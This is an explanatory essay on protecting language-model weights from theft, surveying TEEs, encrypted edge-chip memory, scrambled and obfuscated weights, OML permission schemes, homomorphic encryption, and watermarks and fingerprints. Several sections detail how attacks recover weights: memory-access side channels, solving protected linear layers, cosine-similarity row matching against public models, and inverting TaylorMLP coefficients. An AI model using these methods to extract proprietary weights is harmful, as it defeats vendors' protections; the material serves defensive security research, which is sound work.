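*Activation Functions Considered Harmful (2025)* recovers weights from a record of which parts of memory a protected program uses. The operating system can often see which parts are used because it manages the program's memory, even when it can't read the contents. The small layer from the beginning gives a simplified example. Its first output is 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ + 0.5, and the next step replaces negative results with zero. If the program runs different code for negative results, an observer can tell from the memory use whether a result is negative.

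Suppose the attacker sets x₂ and x₃ to zero and varies x₁. The behaviour changes at x₁ = −1, so the first weight must equal the added number. When only x₂ varies, the behaviour changes at 0.5, so the second weight is −2 times the added number. When only x₃ varies, it changes at −0.25, so the third weight is 4 times the added number. The attacker therefore knows that the three weights and the added number are in the ratio 1 : −2 : 4 : 1, without having seen any of them. The attacker still doesn't know their common scale, but in a network like this can correct for it in the next layer.

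Such methods suit small models that run on the main processor. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* estimates that an older way of stealing models, by querying them, takes about 100 runs per weight, and its own attack needs fewer. Even at one run per weight and 1,000 runs per second, stealing the bank's model would take more than two years. The bank's model also does most of its arithmetic on the GPU, where the processor's operating system can't observe it in the same way.

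Attackers may also be able to learn weights by measuring the hardware's power use. Earlier work reported that small GPUs leak weights through such physical signals, but *ML Models Are Not Ciphers (2026)* argues that extracting weights by power analysis is harder than people think.

### Shielding only part of a model

Some designs run part of a model inside a TEE and the rest on an ordinary GPU, because older TEEs were too slow or too small for a whole model. One of these, Slalom, gives the GPU the multiplications, which make up most of the work, and checks the results inside the TEE. The TEE can also hide the user's input from the GPU by adding random numbers r to it, since

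W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

In the small layer, take x = (4, 2, 1) and r = (3, 5, 2). The GPU receives only their sum, (7, 7, 3), and returns (2.5, 5.5). The TEE subtracts Wr = (0.5, 2), which it calculated in advance, to get Wx = (2, 3.5), and b can then be added. The GPU never sees x, but it needs W to do the multiplication, so this method protects the user's data, but not the vendor's weights, from the machine's owner.

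A vendor could instead keep a few layers entirely inside the TEE. The machine's owner would still see those layers' inputs and outputs, because the neighbouring layers run on the ordinary GPU. If a protected layer is as simple as y = Wx + b, the owner can calculate its weights from them. In a layer with three inputs, each row has three weights and one entry of b, so four suitable inputs and their outputs give four equations for the four unknowns.

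A language model's layers are more complicated, and solving for their weights would be much harder. But a thief can train substitutes on the recorded inputs and outputs. If the vendor fine-tuned an open-weight model, the thief could start from the corresponding public layers. Hiding 4 of 80 layers leaves 95% of the layers' weights unprotected, and the thief only needs adequate substitutes for the other four layers. GPUs that can protect a whole model have made it less necessary to hide only some layers in data centres, though not on phones and other small devices.

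### Tessera and edge chips

On many small devices, the main processor and the AI accelerator share the same memory chips. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) demonstrated an attack on one such device, the Jetson AGX Xavier, an NVIDIA computer for robots and similar machines. With administrator rights, and without exploiting a security flaw, the attack recovered every byte of the weights of three small models from the shared memory.

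Naskar proposes keeping the weights encrypted even in memory. A small decryption circuit on the chip sits between the memory and the accelerator. It decrypts 64 bytes at a time as the accelerator fetches them and stores the result in on-chip memory that the main processor can't read. Only the part of the model in use is unencrypted at any moment, much as a film player decrypts only a few seconds at a time.

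Like the cipher described earlier, the circuit combines the data with a string of bits. It calculates those bits from the key and the memory address, so it can start calculating them before the data arrives. On three test machines, software took 4 to 17 nanoseconds to calculate the bits for one block, while reading the block from memory took 39 to 72 nanoseconds.

Using the address also avoids a leak that would occur if every block used the same key bits. The weight 0.5 from the earlier example would then encrypt to 1100111001011010. A weight of zero is sixteen 0s, so it would encrypt to the key bits themselves, 1111011001011010. Anyone who compared the two encrypted weights, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, would get 0011100000000000, which is the unencrypted 0.5. Many models contain a lot of zeros, so this could expose much of the file.

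Each model key goes to the device encrypted with that device's public key, together with a hash that identifies the approved app. The chip checks the app before loading the key. A customer who copied the encrypted file to another device could not use it there.

Nobody has built the chip yet. Naskar projects that it would keep 98.4% of the memory's speed, or 22.1 GB per second, based on measurements of existing hardware and a model of the new circuit. That would let a 4 GB model produce at most five or six tokens per second. The bank's model needs about 125 times as much data per second, so it would require a far larger version of the chip.

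The design also does not detect changes to the encrypted weights. Without knowing the key, an attacker can flip the first bit of the encrypted 0.5 so that it decrypts to −0.5. Such tampering is a greater danger to a car that relies on the model than to the vendor's secrets, and Naskar calls the lack of detection the most important gap to close before anyone uses the design in a product. Attacks that measure the chip's power use or open the chip are not covered either.

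### A chip that never releases weights

Banks already use hardware security modules, sealed devices that hold a secret key and use it on request but have no command for reading it out. A manufacturer could build a similar device for models. The vendor would load the weights, and the device would accept text and return text. Because customers couldn't run their own programs on it, they would have far fewer ways to look for a flaw than on a GPU.

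Weights are harder to protect this way than a key because they are much larger. A security module can erase a 32-byte key almost instantly if somebody opens the case. The weights take up 140 GB, so the device would have to store them encrypted and erase only the key. It would also need memory as fast as a large GPU's, and would have to either leave the weights there unencrypted or include circuits that could decrypt them at that speed. The vendor would want this memory inside the sealed case, where a customer couldn't insert an interposer like the one in TEE.fail without setting off the sensors.

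The bank would pay for a machine that runs only the models its maker allows. It might accept this limit for a model it expects to use for years, but a general-purpose GPU would also let it run new models as they are released.

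## Scrambled, locked and watermarked weights

A vendor whose customers lack protected GPUs can change the model itself. Some changes are meant to make a copy useless without a secret, and others mark it so the vendor can recognise it later. Researchers have put a lot of work into both. Half of the defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed deal with model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

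### Scrambled weights

Swapping rows doesn't hinder a thief if any runtime can still use the file. Several research systems therefore scramble the weights so that they give wrong results, and keep the secret needed to correct those results in a TEE on the main processor. The ordinary GPU does the multiplications, as in Slalom, but unlike in Slalom it never receives the true weights.

Suppose the TEE multiplies the first row of W in the small layer from the beginning by 4 and the second by 2, then swaps them. The GPU receives the rows (2, 0, −1) and (2, −4, 8). For the input (4, 2, 1), it returns 7 and 8. The TEE swaps these back and divides by its secret factors, which gives 8/4 = 2 and 7/2 = 3.5. Adding b gives 2.5 and −0.5, as before. In a large table, these corrections take far less work than the GPU's multiplications.

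The machine's owner can see the input, the scrambled table and the GPU's results, but not the factors or the order. But the next layer's input also goes to the GPU, so the owner can see that 8 becomes 2.5. For the input (4, 1, 1), 12 becomes 3.5. When the GPU's result rises by 4, the next layer's input rises by 1, so the factor must be 4.

A system can hide the inputs by adding random numbers, but the TEE then has to calculate a correction for each set of numbers. To save time, some designs prepare a few sets in advance and reuse them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this reuse to work out the secret order layer by layer until all the weights have leaked.

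Models fine-tuned from a public one have a further weakness, because a thief can match their scrambled rows to the public model's rows. Multiplying a row by 4 keeps the proportions of its numbers, and so its direction. Suppose a row in the public model is (0.5, −1.1, 1.9). Its cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.998 with (2, −4, 8) but −0.18 with (2, 0, −1), so the thief can tell that (2, −4, 8) is the matching row. Wang and colleagues used this comparison against five widely adopted schemes in 2025, then proposed a replacement called ArrowCloak, which changes each row's direction by adding a different multiple of one secret vector.

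Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, also broke ArrowCloak. Because the scheme shifts every row along the same line, they could estimate that line from the whole table, remove it and compare the rest with the public model. They matched at least 99.92% of the rows correctly in each of six tests. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs, and the attack didn't require querying the model or any training data.

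ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues point out that this argument runs in the wrong direction, because a security proof has to show that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the hard problem.

Adding more secret vectors makes the model harder to rebuild but gives the TEE more work. With 512 of them in BERT, a small language model, the attack still found the right order, but the rebuilt model agreed with the original only 48% of the time, no better than guessing between two answers. A typical table in BERT has 768 rows and 768 columns, and removing 512 secret vectors takes more multiplications than multiplying by the table itself, so the TEE saves no work by handing off the calculation.

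Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* why this trade-off keeps recurring. Adding a completely random table to W would hide it well, but the TEE would then have to multiply every input by that table, which is as much work as it was meant to offload. Designers instead use changes that take little computation to undo, such as reordering, scaling, altering a few entries or adding a few shared vectors. These changes leave enough of the original directions for a thief to build a good copy.

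The same researchers propose two further kinds of mixing. With these, the thief's copies were on average no better than copies made by someone who could only query the model. The researchers tested the new scheme only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and do not claim the scheme is secure in general.

All these row-matching attacks start from the public model. A vendor that trained its weights from scratch is better protected, because the thief has nothing to compare them with.

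### The 2001 result on obfuscation

A vendor would prefer to do without the TEE and hide the secret in the program so that its holder learns nothing from the code. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues examined this idea in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001). They required an obfuscated program to act as a black box, meaning that an efficient attacker with the code can learn no yes-or-no fact that someone couldn't also learn by running the program on chosen inputs without seeing the code. They proved that no method can achieve this for every program, if some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, which most cryptography also assumes.

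A simplified version of their proof uses a program with two jobs. The first is to output a secret number β if the input is another secret number α, and 0 otherwise. The second is to take a program as input and output 1 if that program turns α into β. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs will almost never guess α, so they see only 0s, just as they would from a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has the code, however well disguised, can give the program its own code as input and get a 1.

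Neural networks can carry out any fixed logical calculation, so no method can hide all of them this well either. But the programs in the proof are contrived, and the theorem does not show that a particular language model's weights are impossible to hide. It also doesn't rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation, such as indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that an attacker can't tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original.

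Even perfect obfuscation would not stop a thief from copying the obfuscated program and running it. The vendor would still need a permission check inside the program.

### OML: permission for every input

OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal), a proposal from Cheng and colleagues, puts such a check inside the model. Customers run the model on their own machines, the owner can charge for each use, and the model answers well only when the owner has approved the input.

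For each input, the customer's machine calculates a short code from the input and sends it to the owner. The owner signs the code with a secret key and returns the signature, which serves as a permission for that input. The model's answer should be close to the original model's with a valid permission and much worse without one. The signing key never leaves the owner, so a dishonest customer can't share it along with the file, as they could if a single key unlocked the model permanently. But the machine has to contact the owner for every input, so the model can't be used offline.

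The proposal defines security through two games. In both, the attacker has the complete model file, can alter it, and has received permissions for N inputs.

- **Extraction resistance:** the attacker produces a separate model that needs no permission, and wins if its answer to a new input is close to the original's.
- **Permission forgery resistance:** the attacker receives a new input, and wins by finding a permission that makes the protected model answer it well.

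A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a small chance of winning.

Digital signatures already make permissions hard to forge, but it is harder to stop someone from extracting the model, because a working model has to be somewhere in the file. One of the designs that Cheng and colleagues describe builds the permission check into ReLU, the step that replaces a negative number z with zero. Instead of max(z, 0), the model calculates max(z, 1 − v), where v is 1 if the permission is valid and 0 if it isn't. The small layer's outputs of 2.5 and −0.5 correctly become 2.5 and 0 with a valid permission, but 2.5 and 1 without one, and the error carries into later layers. However, someone who watches a single authorised run can see that v is 1 and replace it with a fixed 1. The design uses software obfuscation to make v hard to find, though its authors expect that a dedicated team could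 eventually break any such obfuscation.

Perfect protection is provably impossible against someone with unlimited permissions, who can train a copy on the model's answers. The number of answers that is enough for a good copy grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the thief will accept, so halving the error raises that number about fourfold. The owner therefore has to limit the number of permissions.

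According to a further theorem, indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough to build OML, but the proof seems to have a gap. It relies on the claim that a tool for removing the check would also have to work on an equivalent program in which the check is inseparable from the model. The proof doesn't show that such a program exists, and a tool that worked on both versions would not distinguish between them. In any case, this kind of obfuscation is far too slow for large models.

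OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues actually built, doesn't prevent unauthorised use. Companies that host the model pay a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors then ask the hosted models secret questions to which the owner has trained in unusual answers. If a model gives one of these answers and the host has no matching record, the host loses its deposit. A host that leaves a share α of its uses unreported has a chance of

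1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

of being caught by n such questions. If it hides 5% of its uses, 100 questions catch it 99.4% of the time. This can deter a company that offers the model to the public. It can't deter a bank that runs an unreported copy internally, because the inspectors can't ask that copy anything.

### CryptoTensors and TaylorMLP

CryptoTensors, an encrypted file format that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, offers much weaker guarantees than OML but works with existing software. It encrypts each tensor with its own random key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The file also contains two sets of rules, one for the program that loads the model and one for the key server that releases the master key. A signature makes any change to these rules detectable.

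CryptoTensors requires permission only when the model loads, while OML requires it for every input. Once a CryptoTensors model has loaded, an administrator can copy the key and the decrypted weights from memory. This would count as successful extraction under OML's definition, but Zhu and colleagues did not design CryptoTensors to prevent it.

TaylorMLP, a method from 2024, is meant to give users weights that work without a key but hide the originals. It replaces some of the weights with the coefficients of Taylor series, which approximate a function by a polynomial. The converted model typically runs up to eight times more slowly, which would give customers a reason to pay for the original.

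Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the converted weights in six models, the largest with 13 billion weights. Each attack took less than ten minutes and cost between 1 and 22 cents. According to the published formulas, the file contains w · f′(u) and w · f″(u)/2 for a weight w, where f is a known function and u is a hidden number. An attacker can divide one by the other to cancel w, solve the resulting equation for u, and then calculate w.

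Yang and colleagues also propose formal tests for future schemes. In these tests, the attacker receives everything an honest user does, including the key. CryptoTensors would fail them because an authorised user's key decrypts the weights.

### Computing on encrypted weights

With homomorphic encryption, the vendor encrypts the weights and keeps the key, so the customer's machine doesn't need to hold it. Someone who watches every step on the bank's server learns the architecture but not the weights.

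A toy example shows how a server can calculate with encrypted numbers. The vendor chooses the secret number 101. To encrypt a 1, it adds an even number and a multiple of 101, for example 1 + 6 + 505 = 512. It encrypts another 1 as 1 + 4 + 707 = 712. To decrypt a number, the vendor divides it by 101 and looks at the remainder, where odd means 1 and even means 0. The server, which doesn't know the secret, multiplies 512 by 712 and gets 364,544. The vendor divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the answer is 1, the correct result for 1 × 1.

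The two original numbers had remainders of 7 and 5, and their product has a remainder of 35. Multiplying by 712 once more gives a remainder of 74, which is wrong because it is even. Real systems have to reduce this growing noise repeatedly, without decrypting anything, through a computationally heavy step called bootstrapping.

*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, October 2026) reports how long it takes to run GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million weights, under encryption. On an NVIDIA H100, processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each token of the answer took 544 seconds, so a 100-token answer would take more than 16 hours. Without the paper's optimisations, each token took 4,715 seconds. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes running all 32 layers of a larger encrypted model, with 8 billion weights, on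 one H100.

These systems solve the opposite problem, hiding a user's prompt from a server that knows the weights. In *Cerium* (2025), for instance, the weights stay on the server, and in *TurboFHE* (2026) the client encrypts the input and decrypts the answer. Encrypting the weights as well would normally slow the calculation further. Cheng and colleagues estimate that homomorphic encryption often makes a calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. A server that normally produces 20 tokens per second would then take between 50 seconds and 83 minutes per token.

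The bank would also have to send every encrypted answer to the vendor for decryption, so it would lose offline use and much of its privacy. If the vendor gave the bank the key instead, the bank could decrypt the weights.

### Watermarks in the weights

A watermark in the weights is a pattern of small changes that only the owner knows. In a simple version, the owner picks 10,000 weights at random and assigns each a plus or a minus. If the weights are typically about 0.02 from zero, the owner adds 0.0012 to those with a plus and subtracts 0.0012 from those with a minus. To check a suspect file, the owner reverses the sign of the minus weights and adds up all 10,000. In an unmarked file, the positive and negative numbers mostly cancel, leaving a total around 2 above or below zero. The mark adds 10,000 × 0.0012 = 12 to that total, and a total that large is very unlikely to occur by chance.

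Brown and colleagues used a mark of this strength to store 128 bits in one layer, recording when and where a copy was made. Calculating the mark took a tenth of a second. They could still read all 128 bits after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

The same method could give each customer a different mark. Five bits are enough to tell thirty banks apart, and the vendor can add them before delivery. But customers can damage the marks by combining their copies. If two banks compare otherwise identical files, every difference comes from the marks, and averaging the files halves the strength of each mark.

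The owner can read a watermark in the weights only with access to the suspect file. A thief can also reorder or rescale the rows of weights without changing the model's answers, so the owner may first have to match them to the original rows, much as attackers do with scrambled weights.

### Fingerprints and THEMIS

If a stolen model runs behind someone else's website, the owner can only ask it questions, but can still identify it by a fingerprint. The owner trains the model to give a particular answer to a secret question that nobody else is likely to ask, and later asks the suspect service that question. For OML 1.0, Cheng and colleagues trained about 1,000 fingerprints into a model with 7 billion weights and lost almost no accuracy. However, a thief who learns the questions can block them, and the owner may have to reveal some to prove a claim.

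Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, applied the idea to phone apps whose developers had added no mark of their own. Their tool is meant for app stores, which would unpack an app, extract its model, convert it to an editable form, add the fingerprint and rebuild the app. Phone models don't normally support training, so the tool directly calculates new weights for the last layer, which gives each possible answer a score. For pictures that contain a secret pattern, the tool swaps the score of the right answer with that of a chosen wrong one and solves for weights that produce the swapped scores. One marked banknote-recognition app identified a 20-euro note as 50 euros when the picture contained the pattern.

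The tool marked 327 of 403 Android apps (81.14%). It failed on the others because they resisted rebuilding or because it could not extract their encrypted models.

Huang and colleagues also tested the fingerprint on standard image tasks. With plenty of suitable pictures, the marked models produced the secret answer 93% to 99% of the time and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. With only artificial data, the rate fell to between 80% and 90%, and accuracy fell by 3.5 to 12.8 points, which many developers would not accept. The researchers count a model as marked if it produces the secret answer at least 40% of the time, well above the rate for unmarked models.

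The fingerprints also survived three methods of training a new model on the marked model's answers, with success rates of at least 82%. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the fingerprints survive fine-tuning or pruning (removing less important weights), arguing that phone models can't be trained. This argument is weak because REOM converts most such models into a trainable form and THEMIS itself makes them editable.

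### Which marks survive

Quantisation seems to damage fingerprints the least. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that trained-in fingerprints still worked after quantisation, and that in most models they also survived fine-tuning on two other datasets. The fingerprints in OML 1.0 were less durable, with roughly half or more surviving further training. Extensive fine-tuning can also weaken methods that compare the weights themselves.

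Some newer methods compare how two models process the same inputs and add nothing to the model, so they can help an owner who never marked it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) introduces one such method. Its similarity score was close to 1 between the original and every fine-tuned version tested, and it stayed stable after pruning.

Whether a watermark or fingerprint survives merging depends on how it was embedded. Cheng and colleagues cite tests in which one kind of trained-in fingerprint lasted as long as the merged model was still useful, while a watermark hidden in quantised weights did not. Distillation is a greater threat because the new model never contains the old weights. THEMIS withstood distillation in small image classifiers, but Cheng and colleagues consider the methods that survive it too immature for models that generate text.

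Most of these tests change the model in ways an ordinary user might. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), for example, describes quantising to 8 and 4 bits, removing up to half of the weights, and fine-tuning on four public datasets. Fewer of the studies include the harder test of a thief who knows that a mark exists and tries to remove it.

### From a mark to a claim

A watermark that identifies the customer can show which of the vendor's thirty banks a leaked copy came from, something the vendor's contracts don't establish. It doesn't show whether the bank's managers, an employee or an intruder took the copy. The bank could also argue that the vendor leaked it, since the vendor made the marked file.

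The vendor should therefore record each mark with an independent party before delivery. Otherwise a court has little reason to trust the mark, because anyone with a weights file can choose the pluses and minuses afterwards to fit the weights, and so "find" a perfect watermark in somebody else's model.

With good records, the vendor can demand payment from the bank or ask a website to remove the copy. But the watermark is only a pattern in the weights or an extra answer to a rare question, so it doesn't show the vendor where the copy is or stop it from running. Zhu and colleagues therefore call watermarking passive. People ran, converted and merged Mistral's leaked model despite its watermark.
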